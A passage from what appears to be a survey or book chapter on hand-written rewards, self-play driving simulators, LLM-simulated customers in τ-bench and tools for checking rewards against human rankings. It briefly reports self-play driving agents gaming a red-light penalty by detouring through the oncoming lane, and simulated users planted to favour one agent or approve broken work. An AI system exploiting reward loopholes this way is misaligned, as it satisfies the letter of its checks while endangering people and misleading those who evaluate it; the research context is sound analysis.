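where a is its maximum acceleration, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the car in front and s\* a safety margin. The exponent δ controls how the car eases off as it nears the desired speed.

In an example with invented values, a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and its driver wants to do 15, with a = 1.5, δ = 4 and a margin of 20 metres. If the gap is 40 metres, the car accelerates at 1.5 × (1 − 0.41 − 0.25) ≈ 0.5 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to 20 metres, the last term becomes 1 and the car brakes at about 0.6 metres per second squared.

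Cars driven by this formula follow the middle of their lane and keep their distance. They are predictable, like the hand-coded drivers in Pan and colleagues' merging experiment. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that this predictability makes tests too easy. On one widely used benchmark, a simple planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions can get nearly full marks without anticipating what anyone else will do.

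A reward can produce less uniform traffic, because the drivers have to work out how to get past each other. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used a reward with only three terms: +1 for reaching a destination, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. Across 10,000 new traffic scenarios, an average of about 0.4% of the simulated road users in each scenario collided and 0.3% left the road. Leading imitation models, which learn from recordings of real traffic, had collisions in 5–6% of scenarios and cars off the road in 6–12%, although the recorded people hardly ever did either. The two sets of figures count slightly different things, but the drivers trained on a reward seem closer than the imitation models to real people in how rarely they collide or leave the road.

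Driving agents trained on such hand-written rewards also move less like people. According to *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), they may accelerate unnaturally to reach their goals and swerve too sharply to avoid collisions, since the reward penalises neither.

### A different reward for every driver

Gigaflow (2025) added more reward terms and varied their weights from driver to driver, much as Hidden-Utility Self-Play does for cooks. Its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a similar but smaller system in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They built it on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car.

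Each driver earns 0.25 points per waypoint and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 0.05 loses 0.1 points in a crash, less than it earns for one waypoint, while a driver with C = 1 loses 2 points, or eight waypoints' worth. Other terms, most with their own random weights, cover red lights, harsh acceleration, leaving the road and keeping to the lane. A single network takes the driver's reward weights as input and learns a driving style for each combination.

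Different weights produced different driving, though not always in proportion. Vehicles with C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of vehicle pairs include at least one such vehicle if C is spread evenly. The penalty for leaving the road mattered only at the low end of its range. Drivers with weights from 0.25 to 1 left the road equally often, so much of the variety the designers built into this term did not appear in the driving.

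Sisask and colleagues then set all the penalties to their maximum and compared the driving with real traffic rules.

| Situation | What the trained driver did |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian waiting at a crossing | Stopped in 39% of cases |
| Pedestrian already walking across | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, drove in front in 15% |
| Side road with a line where cars must give way | The car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases |
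| Turn that required a change of lane | Turned from the wrong lane once in 128 cases, but changed lane only 1–3 seconds before left turns |

Hiding the give-way lines changed who yielded in only one of 63 cases, so the drivers were probably ignoring the lines and negotiating by speed and position. No vehicles collided in these cases, but a person on the main road would not expect to have to give way. The penalty for running a red light applied only to crossing a line across the incoming lane, so some drivers avoided it by driving round the end of the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected, and most of the others came from a difference between the training simulator and the test.

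Most of these failures concern things the reward omitted. It had no term for giving way at lines or for how to treat pedestrians, beyond the general penalty for hitting something. The researchers could add a penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian, but they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way properly. The study also measured the drivers against traffic rules rather than the people of Tartu, who may not always stop for pedestrians either. Recorded American traffic gives a more direct comparison. On those routes, the better of the researchers' two models made 62% more progress than the recorded drivers, and Gigaflow made 46% more.

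### Holding drivers close to human data

Instead of writing ever more rules, developers can add a term for driving like a person. SPACeR, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses a reference policy trained on recorded human driving. In each state s, the reference policy gives every action a a probability π_ref(a | s), and the simulated driver's reward is

r = r_task + α log π_ref(a | s),

where r_task covers goals, collisions and leaving the road. If people brake gently half the time in some situation and swerve once in 200 times, the second term is −0.7α for braking and −5.3α for swerving. A further penalty applies during training when the driver's overall mix of actions departs from the reference policy's. This is only partly a hand-written reward, since the human-like term comes from data.

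The researchers scored realism with the method of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares the speeds, interactions and road positions of simulated cars with those in recordings. They compared the results with those of two imitation models, SMART and CAT-K. SMART, which ranked first in the challenge in 2024, predicts the next short movement of every car, and CAT-K is similar.

| Driver | Overall realism | Realism of movement | Distance from recorded path |
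|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.7 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.5 m |

CAT-K, SPACeR's reference policy, was the most realistic. The reward-only driver scores only 0.01 below SMART on overall realism, yet it strays about seven times as far from the path a person took. SMART loses points for collisions, which occur at a rate of 17%. Models with almost the same realism score can therefore be unlike people in quite different ways. SPACeR's practical advantage is that it simulates over nine times as many scenarios per second as the imitation models.

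The human data need not be extensive. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues gave simulated drivers +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and penalised departures from a policy that imitates recorded drivers. The simulated practice totalled about 60 years of driving. The researchers then placed each trained driver among replayed recordings of people.

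| Human driving data | Collisions caused by the driver | Left the road | Reached goal without incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

Adding half an hour of human data cut the agents' collisions by two-thirds, and the researchers report that it also made the driving more realistic. Agents without the data tended to squeeze through narrow gaps where agents with it waited. But the agents with the data also left the road more often, so the share of trips without incident hardly changed. The human drivers around them were replayed from recordings and could not react, whereas in real traffic someone might have braked for an agent squeezing through a gap, or been frightened by it.

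The benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026 tests how drivers cope with different kinds of traffic. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. Scores are averaged over 1,000 busy scenarios.

| Driver tested | Self-play traffic | Intelligent Driver Model | SMART traffic | Replayed people |
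|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, simple reward | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play driver did best in traffic made up of drivers trained like itself and worst in traffic replayed from recordings of people. SMART, which was trained on recordings from the same dataset, did best in the replayed traffic. The self-play driver may have done worse there partly because replayed drivers cannot make way for it. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the kitchens, where self-play agents relied on partners behaving as they did. The scores measure driving success, not how realistic each kind of traffic is.

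### Why a good match does not reveal what people want

Even if one of these agents matched people's behaviour perfectly, its reward might not be what people want, because many other rewards would produce the same behaviour.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy there is a hidden reward that makes it optimal, given a partner who maximises the ordinary score. Their proof also shows how to construct such rewards. It counts randomness as slightly valuable, with a weight α, so that somebody who doesn't always do the same thing can still be optimal. For a single choice, give the most frequent action a\* any reward b, and give every other action a

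R(a) = b + α log(P(a) / P(a\*)),

where P is how often the person takes each action. If a cook picks tomatoes 80% of the time and onions 20%, and α = 1, then onions must be worth log(0.2/0.8) ≈ 1.4 points less than tomatoes. Rewards of 0 and −1.4 fit, and so do 10 and 8.6.

In a longer task, b can differ in every state, provided that the other rewards compensate for what follows. For example, a reward that gives the cook points for standing beside the tomatoes can predict the same moves as one that takes points away. In Ng, Harada and Russell's reward shaping, each choice of potentials likewise gives a new reward with the same best policy. Some reward was bound to fit the behaviour, so a reward that fits is weak evidence about preferences.

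Ng and Russell described this ambiguity in 2000, in early work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Watching the person in other environments can resolve much of the rest, as long as she always acts optimally. If the tomatoes and onions swapped places, for example, a cook who just wanted the nearest ingredient would switch from one to the other.

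This remedy fails when people make mistakes because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone does not separate preferences from errors. A cook who fetches distant tomatoes may like tomatoes, or she may have misjudged the distance or not realised that onion soup earns just as much. Hidden-Utility Self-Play always uses the first explanation, because it treats every departure from the best score as a preference. A helper that guesses wrong can do badly. Without assumptions about how people err, whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make it fall short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible helper.

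People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building them into the inference of preferences from behaviour. Somebody still has to choose these assumptions, and judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

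For many simulations, the question may not matter. A self-driving car has to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road, but not her reasons for doing so. As Cornelisse and colleagues noted in 2025, whether a model of human behaviour is acceptable depends on its use. Likewise, the tomato cook's partner should keep onions out of her pot as long as she keeps cooking tomatoes, whether she likes them or has misread the map.

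This defence is weaker when conditions change. If someone points out that onion soup earns the same, the cook who misunderstood will switch, but the one who likes tomatoes will not. Two models that fitted her past behaviour equally well would then make different predictions. Developers often use simulations to study new conditions, such as how people will react to a robot that isn't on the streets yet.

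Another reply is to train with a wide range of wrong rewards instead of looking for the right one, as Gigaflow and Hidden-Utility Self-Play do. Yu and colleagues prove that if people follow fixed policies, there is always a mixture of hidden rewards that would train an agent almost as well as real people would. But the theorem doesn't identify the mixture, and weights drawn at random are unlikely to match it. Simulated traffic made of such drivers can show that a self-driving car handles reckless people badly, but estimating how often the car would crash in Tartu would require knowing how many of the city's drivers are reckless.

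## Simulated users and rule-based success checks compared with real people

To test an assistant that answers customers' messages, the owner of the parcel robot would need a simulated user that can hold a conversation, whereas a simulated driver only has to move. She would also need a way to decide whether each conversation ended well. Developers commonly use a language model to play the customer and a written rule to judge the outcome, and in 2026 researchers compared both with real people.

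### From agendas to language models

Simulated users are older than large language models. In the 2000s, researchers used them to train dialogue systems by reinforcement learning, which takes more conversations than people would be willing to hold.

A typical rule-based simulator keeps an explicit goal and an agenda. For one of the robot's customers, the goal might be to move a delivery to after 6 p.m. and find out what this costs. The agenda lists what she still has to say, in order: the parcel number, the new time and the question about the fee. When the system asks for the parcel number, the simulator follows a rule to send it and remove it from the agenda. If the system repeats the wrong time, another rule puts a correction at the top. Developers can trace every message to a rule, and they know exactly when the customer has reached her goal. But she rambles, misunderstands or loses patience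 only if somebody writes a rule for it.

When a language model simulates the customer, the developer describes her and what she wants in a paragraph, and the model generates her side of the conversation as it unfolds, so she can respond to almost anything. Her goal is still written down, but how she pursues it depends on the model's tendencies, which nobody chose for this purpose.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

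τ-bench, a benchmark released in June 2024, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In one shop task, a customer wants to swap the desk lamp in her order for the cheapest one available. Any price difference should go to a gift card, and she wants to know how much she will get back. One language model receives this instruction and plays the customer. The agent being tested does not see the instruction. It has the company's policies and a set of tools for looking up and changing records in a database.

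When the conversation ends, a program computes a reward of 1 or 0. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions for a reward of 1. The final database must exactly match the single expected result, and the agent's messages must contain any information the customer asked for, which the program checks by searching for the expected text. Suppose the agent must tell the customer that the refund is $44.08 (an invented figure). An agent that swaps the lamp correctly but writes "about $44" gets 0, the same reward as an agent that makes no changes.

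This is a rule-based reward function with no partial credit. Like the software tests that rejected correct solutions, it can reject good work that its designers did not foresee.

### 451 people in the simulator's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers. The participants covered each of the 165 tasks three times, for a total of 495 conversations. Each person read the customer's instruction, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and rated the service. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

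To measure how closely each model resembled the people, they averaged six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how she asks for or expresses clarity, and how she reacts when things go wrong. Each is an average over several measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite expression. If this share is M for the simulator and H for people, the measure scores

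100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (15.3 + 49.0) ≈ 48 on this measure.

The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and found the gap between the two rates in each band. They averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks, and subtracted the result from 100. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings match people's when both fill in the same survey about the same conversations.

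DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 models. The first column of figures shows how closely separate groups of people resembled each other.

| Part of the index | People with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
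| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

About two-thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from style and ratings. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds may not mind if a simulated customer is too polite, so the fifth part of the index is more useful to her than the whole index.

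More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. More capable models had a higher index only among OpenAI's GPT models. When the researchers repeated the test on five simulators with a different agent, the simulators' ranking stayed nearly the same.

### Easier customers and kinder critics

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

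Zhou and colleagues think the simulated customers made the agent's work easier. Among messages from human customers, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered the agent's question with just a name and a postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences with the details the agent needed, and finished the same task in three turns. When an agent looked up the wrong airline booking, the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. Across all tasks, GPT-4o switched to another approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

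The researchers counted these behaviours by matching words and phrases, so the counts are approximate. The score for reactions to errors includes every message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The researchers also did not vary one habit at a time, so the study does not show how much of the 14-point difference in success comes from politeness, early information or anything else.

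Real customers may be even harder for the agent than the study's participants, because the researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which a participant had role-played carelessly or filled in the survey without thought. One author checked the filter on 51 conversations. It rejected 15, and the author would have kept six of those. Removing careless participants makes sense for testing the agent on a given task, but real customers can also be careless.

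Simulated users also rated the agent generously. The researchers looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as close to people's as the average model's. It rated the agent 1.11 steps higher than people did on a three-step scale of how human the agent seemed, and it was much more willing to use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people only in judging whether the task had succeeded.

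### When the customer and the reward disagree

People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. They judged 33% of those with a reward of 1 to have failed or only partly succeeded. If both figures use the same definition of success, customers were no more likely to be satisfied with the outcome when the reward was 1.

Rewards were weakly associated with people's verdicts, at 0.168 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. If the 495 conversations were independent, chance would produce an association that strong in about one study in a thousand. Zhou and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call the reward "orthogonal" to the quality that people perceived, but the association is far too weak for the reward to replace asking customers.

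The rule may be wrong in all these cases, but a satisfied customer is weak evidence that the agent did the job. The participants saw the chat and some traces of the agent's work, but not the database or the expected result. If the agent had told them it had exchanged a keyboard but had ordered the wrong model, they would probably have ticked "task completed", because they received no actual keyboard to check.

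Some participants may also have asked for the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues ran a separate study of τ-bench with human customers. They manually classified 90 conversations with a reward of 0, half with people and half with simulated users.

| Who caused the failure | People as customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
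| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

If a person forgets to make one of her two assigned requests, the agent can do everything she asks and leave her satisfied, but it will still get a reward of 0 because the database won't match the written task. Her rating and the reward are both correct, since the rating measures whether the agent did what she asked and the reward measures whether the written task was completed. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement in Zhou and colleagues' study, though the agent there was more capable and the researchers had filtered out careless participants.

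The opposite disagreement can also occur when the agent has done nothing wrong. Some customers ask for things the company's policy forbids, such as a refund, and an agent that correctly refuses earns a reward of 1 even though the customer doesn't get what she asked for. Of the conversations in which people reported that policy had prevented them from getting what they wanted, 81% had a reward of 1.

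*Establishing best practices in building rigorous agentic benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) had already reported faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of simulators with people is still reasonably fair, because both face the same faults. But when they compare rewards with people's verdicts, any error in the reward rule shows up as disagreement.

Finding out how often the rule was wrong would require reading the disputed conversations alongside the database records. The existing figures establish only that the reward does not measure the customer's experience. People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to return were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1. Nobody designed the rule to measure those things, but a developer who trained an agent on it would get no warning if the service became unpleasant.

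### Customers in four countries

In a study published in January 2026, Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much the choice of simulator matters, using GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent is the same in every row, but its score varies by almost nine points. Developers who tested different agents with different simulators could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the agents. Sonnet 4.5 may have an unfair advantage because it is newer than the benchmark and could have seen the tasks in training.

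To choose tasks for the human participants, the researchers ran GPT-4o five times on each shop task, with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level, for a total of 18. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in four tasks each, with about 40 people in most participant groups.

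The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and, by design, 50% of the time with the simulated customer. These overall averages are fairly close, but when the tasks are separated into six difficulty levels, the average gap is 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

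Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that normally solves a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so the agent probably failed a few of the "impossible" tasks by chance. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law described earlier. This effect cannot explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, although three tasks are a small sample.

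The simulated customer also matched some groups of people better than others. The researchers recruited White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The gap in the last column is the average difference from the simulated success rates across the six levels, in percentage points.

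| Group | Agent's success rate | Gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

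The difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%. Agents chose the right action but filled in the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English, against 25.2% for the other group. The groups differed in both race and dialect, so the researchers could not determine which features of the conversations caused this. The study also relied on participants to report their own dialect.

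The differences between countries are less certain, and the success rates did not differ significantly. With only 40 people in a group, even a perfect simulator would show a gap of about 5 points by chance, so the difference between Kenya's 15.6 and India's 18.9 may not be meaningful. The American comparison uses several hundred conversations on each side.

A single simulated customer could not have matched both American groups, since the agent's results with them differed by 11 points. A company that relies on a benchmark reporting only one success rate would not learn that its assistant works less well for some customers.

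### Ten planted faults

Researchers who build simulators now have several methods for scoring them. A separate team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, asked in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026) whether those methods would detect a bad simulator. Their study concerns people who work with an agent over many messages to make something, such as a web app, a game or a logo.

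They searched 442,516 real sessions and 20,100 simulated ones for typical failures. They then drew up ten faults based on these failures, earlier research and some obvious defects. The tests themselves used far fewer sessions.

For each test, a language model read a real session and wrote a profile describing the user's goal, requirements and style, and what would satisfy her. A simulator with this profile then worked with a new agent, once normally and once with a planted fault. A good evaluation method should score the faulty version lower. The researchers counted a fault as detected if at least one of a method's measures fell reliably.

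| Planted fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied with any agent | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Approves broken work | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Stops early | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| States all requirements at the start | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Detected | Missed |
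| Drops fixed requirements | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Writes in a different style | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Switches language | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Helps the agent fix its code | Detected | Detected | Detected |

All three existing methods failed to detect favouritism, which the researchers introduced by telling the simulated user to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and praise it more warmly. Each of these conversations can look normal on its own, since some people are lenient. The bias appears only when somebody compares how the same user treats different agents. Favouritism also undermines a benchmark more than the other faults do, because it moves the favoured agent up the ranking.

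The methods also did poorly at detecting simulated users who approve broken work. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues combined each method's measures into one score, the sound simulated user beat the one that approved broken work in only 34%, 37% and 29% of pairs. The faulty user usually scored higher, so a developer who kept only the highest-scoring simulations would have tested mostly with simulated customers who approved broken work.

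This can happen without any planted fault. In one replay, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered two image files and another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

The researchers also tested how often the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index scored a group of sound simulations above a group of faulty ones, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 58% when the fault was favouritism and 55% when it was approval of broken work. A high index therefore does little to rule out a simulated customer who is biased or too easily pleased.

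Their own method detected all ten faults. It compares the ranking of agents that simulated users produce with a reference ranking, compares the behaviour of whole groups, and checks each simulated user against the person it represents. The result deserves some caution because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the method. The reference ranking came from real users' reactions, but the same language model labelled both those reactions and the simulated ones, so the two rankings may share its mistakes. For favouritism, only a small difference separated the new method's success from the failure of SimulatorArena's. Agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.04 under the new method and by 0.03 under SimulatorArena's, where the margin of error just included zero. When every conversation with the favoured agent was biased, the new measure ranked the sound group above the biased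 one 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the best existing measure.

When people compared a normal replay with a faulty one, they identified the faulty one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For favouritism, they were right 53% of the time. These results suggest that reading a few transcripts, a common way to check a simulator, would miss most of the ten faults.

### Attempts at more realistic simulators

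One way to correct simulated customers that are too polite and too forthcoming is to change their prompt. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt for GPT-5-mini, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
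|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Average gap in agent's success | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

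The model became less polite and shared less information at the start, as intended. But it also became too uncertain, and it showed less emotion despite being told to be frustrated. The index fell by 6.3 points, mostly because of the score for reactions to errors, which depends on rare events. If the customer writes ten messages per conversation, a drop in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% means about three fewer in the whole experiment. The gap in success rates also widened, which is harder to dismiss. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a small first attempt and do not rule out that a better prompt could work.

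Seshadri and colleagues tried the narrower change of telling GPT-4o to use polite expressions at most once or twice per conversation. The simulation's match with real people improved by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but worsened by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, which shows how much the results depend on a sentence in the prompt. In another test, they gave the simulated customer a local name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. This improved the match by 7.9 points for India, worsened it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria.

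Other developers train models to act as people. Zhou and colleagues tested four such models, and all scored well below the best general-purpose ones. CoSER-8B, trained for role-play on a literary dataset, had an index of 67.2, and UserLM-8B had 62.0. UserLM-8B sometimes forgot its role and introduced itself as the customer service agent. The most direct comparison is between HumanLike-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was retrained from. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5 and HumanLike-7B scored 59.8, so training the model to sound human made it worse at simulating these customers.

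The agent succeeded less often with all four of these models than with people. The researchers attribute this to small models failing to follow their instructions, so the lower success rates may reflect confused simulated customers rather than realistically demanding ones. None of these models was trained on conversations from human τ-bench customers, and Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting a separate set of human conversations for that purpose.

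Results on longer projects are similar. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues scored six simulators on 351 sessions from 348 people, who wrote in 23 languages. Each of the first three scores runs from 0 to 100.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Behaviour as a group | Match to individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
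| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

A more realistic simulated user is not always better for choosing between agents. MIMESIS-9B, the only one of the six simulators trained to simulate users, behaved much like real people on average but was the worst at ranking agents. The profile-based simulator with Sonnet 5 produced the most lifelike users as a group, but it put 26 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents in the same order as the reference ranking, compared with 30 for SimulatorArena's simulator.

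### What developers can still use simulators for

Zhou and colleagues recommend simulated users for quick, repeatable experiments and for broad comparisons of models, and none of these researchers proposes giving them up. Before releasing an assistant, a developer can run it through thousands of simulated conversations overnight, fix the failures and test it again with the same simulated customers.

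A success rate measured with simulated customers may not hold for real people. If an assistant resolves 78% of simulated customers' requests, the τ-bench results suggest that it might resolve nearer 64% of requests from people. Subtracting 14 points is not a reliable correction, because the difference varied with the simulator, the difficulty of the task and the group of customers. An assistant that fails a task in simulation may also still succeed with people, who completed some tasks that the simulated customer never did.

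Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. The developer should report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators. A hundred human conversations would put the assistant's success rate within about 9 points, which is enough to reveal an error of 14 points. But to distinguish an assistant that succeeds 64% of the time from one that succeeds 69%, the developer would need roughly 1,400 conversations with each. Few developers can recruit that many people for every new version, so they will probably keep making most small comparisons in simulation.

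## Checking and correcting a hand-written reward with human judgements

The parcel robot's owner can find out that 5 points is too small a penalty for a collision without training the robot. She can rank a few possible shifts from best to worst, calculate how her formula ranks them, and see where the two rankings differ. She can then adjust the weights herself, or use a method that corrects the reward or limits the damage it can do. Some of these methods need no further judgements from her, while others need thousands. In most of the published tests, a program supplied the judgements.

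### Comparing two rankings

In 2025, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as a shift. To compute the coefficient, take every pair of runs that the person has compared. Count the pairs that the reward ranks the same way (P) and the opposite way (Q), the pairs that tie only under the reward (X₀) and the pairs that tie only in the person's ranking (Y₀). Then

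coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The paper's example is a car that gets 10 points for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option is risky driving, which ends in a crash on one trip in ten and has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The reward therefore ranks risky driving above staying parked, while most people would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. The last two rows of the table show the effect of a larger penalty for crashing.

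| Return for a crash | Expected return of risky driving | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Pairs tied under the reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A perfect score does not mean the penalty is large enough. At −100, driving still gets a higher average reward than parking if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11. To expose this, the person would also have to rank a driver who crashes on, say, one trip in 20.

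The choice of runs therefore matters a lot. The paper suggests collecting varied runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty task, coefficients based on 12 runs correlated highly with those based on 1,200, but the task's world is very small, and a city might need many more runs.

The coefficient is useful because it requires only a person's ranking, not a true reward. It is also unaffected by differences that don't matter. Doubling every weight doesn't change it, and neither does potential-based shaping if the runs being compared start from the same distribution of states.

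### What designers did with the score

Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps people who design rewards. In the 2025 study of 11 practitioners described earlier, participants picked the better of two rewards far more often when they saw the coefficient. They also rated the mental workload at 2.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 without it, and took about half as long, although the difference in time was not significant after correction for multiple tests. These times don't include ranking the runs, because the researchers generated the "expert's" ranking from the task's true score. The study shows that designers can use the coefficient when the ranking is right, but not how well it works with a real expert's ranking.

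In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), one author watched 148 pairs of clips of a simulated spacecraft landing and chose the better clip in each. Eleven practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights to match the choices for 15 of these pairs. All eleven saw the return that their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient.

Agents trained on the resulting rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts with the coefficient and 20% without it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. With five participants, an average of 20% and a standard error of 20 points would result if one person's agents always reached the pad and the other four people's agents never did. The difference between 63% and 20% was statistically significant, but a single participant could have changed it a lot.

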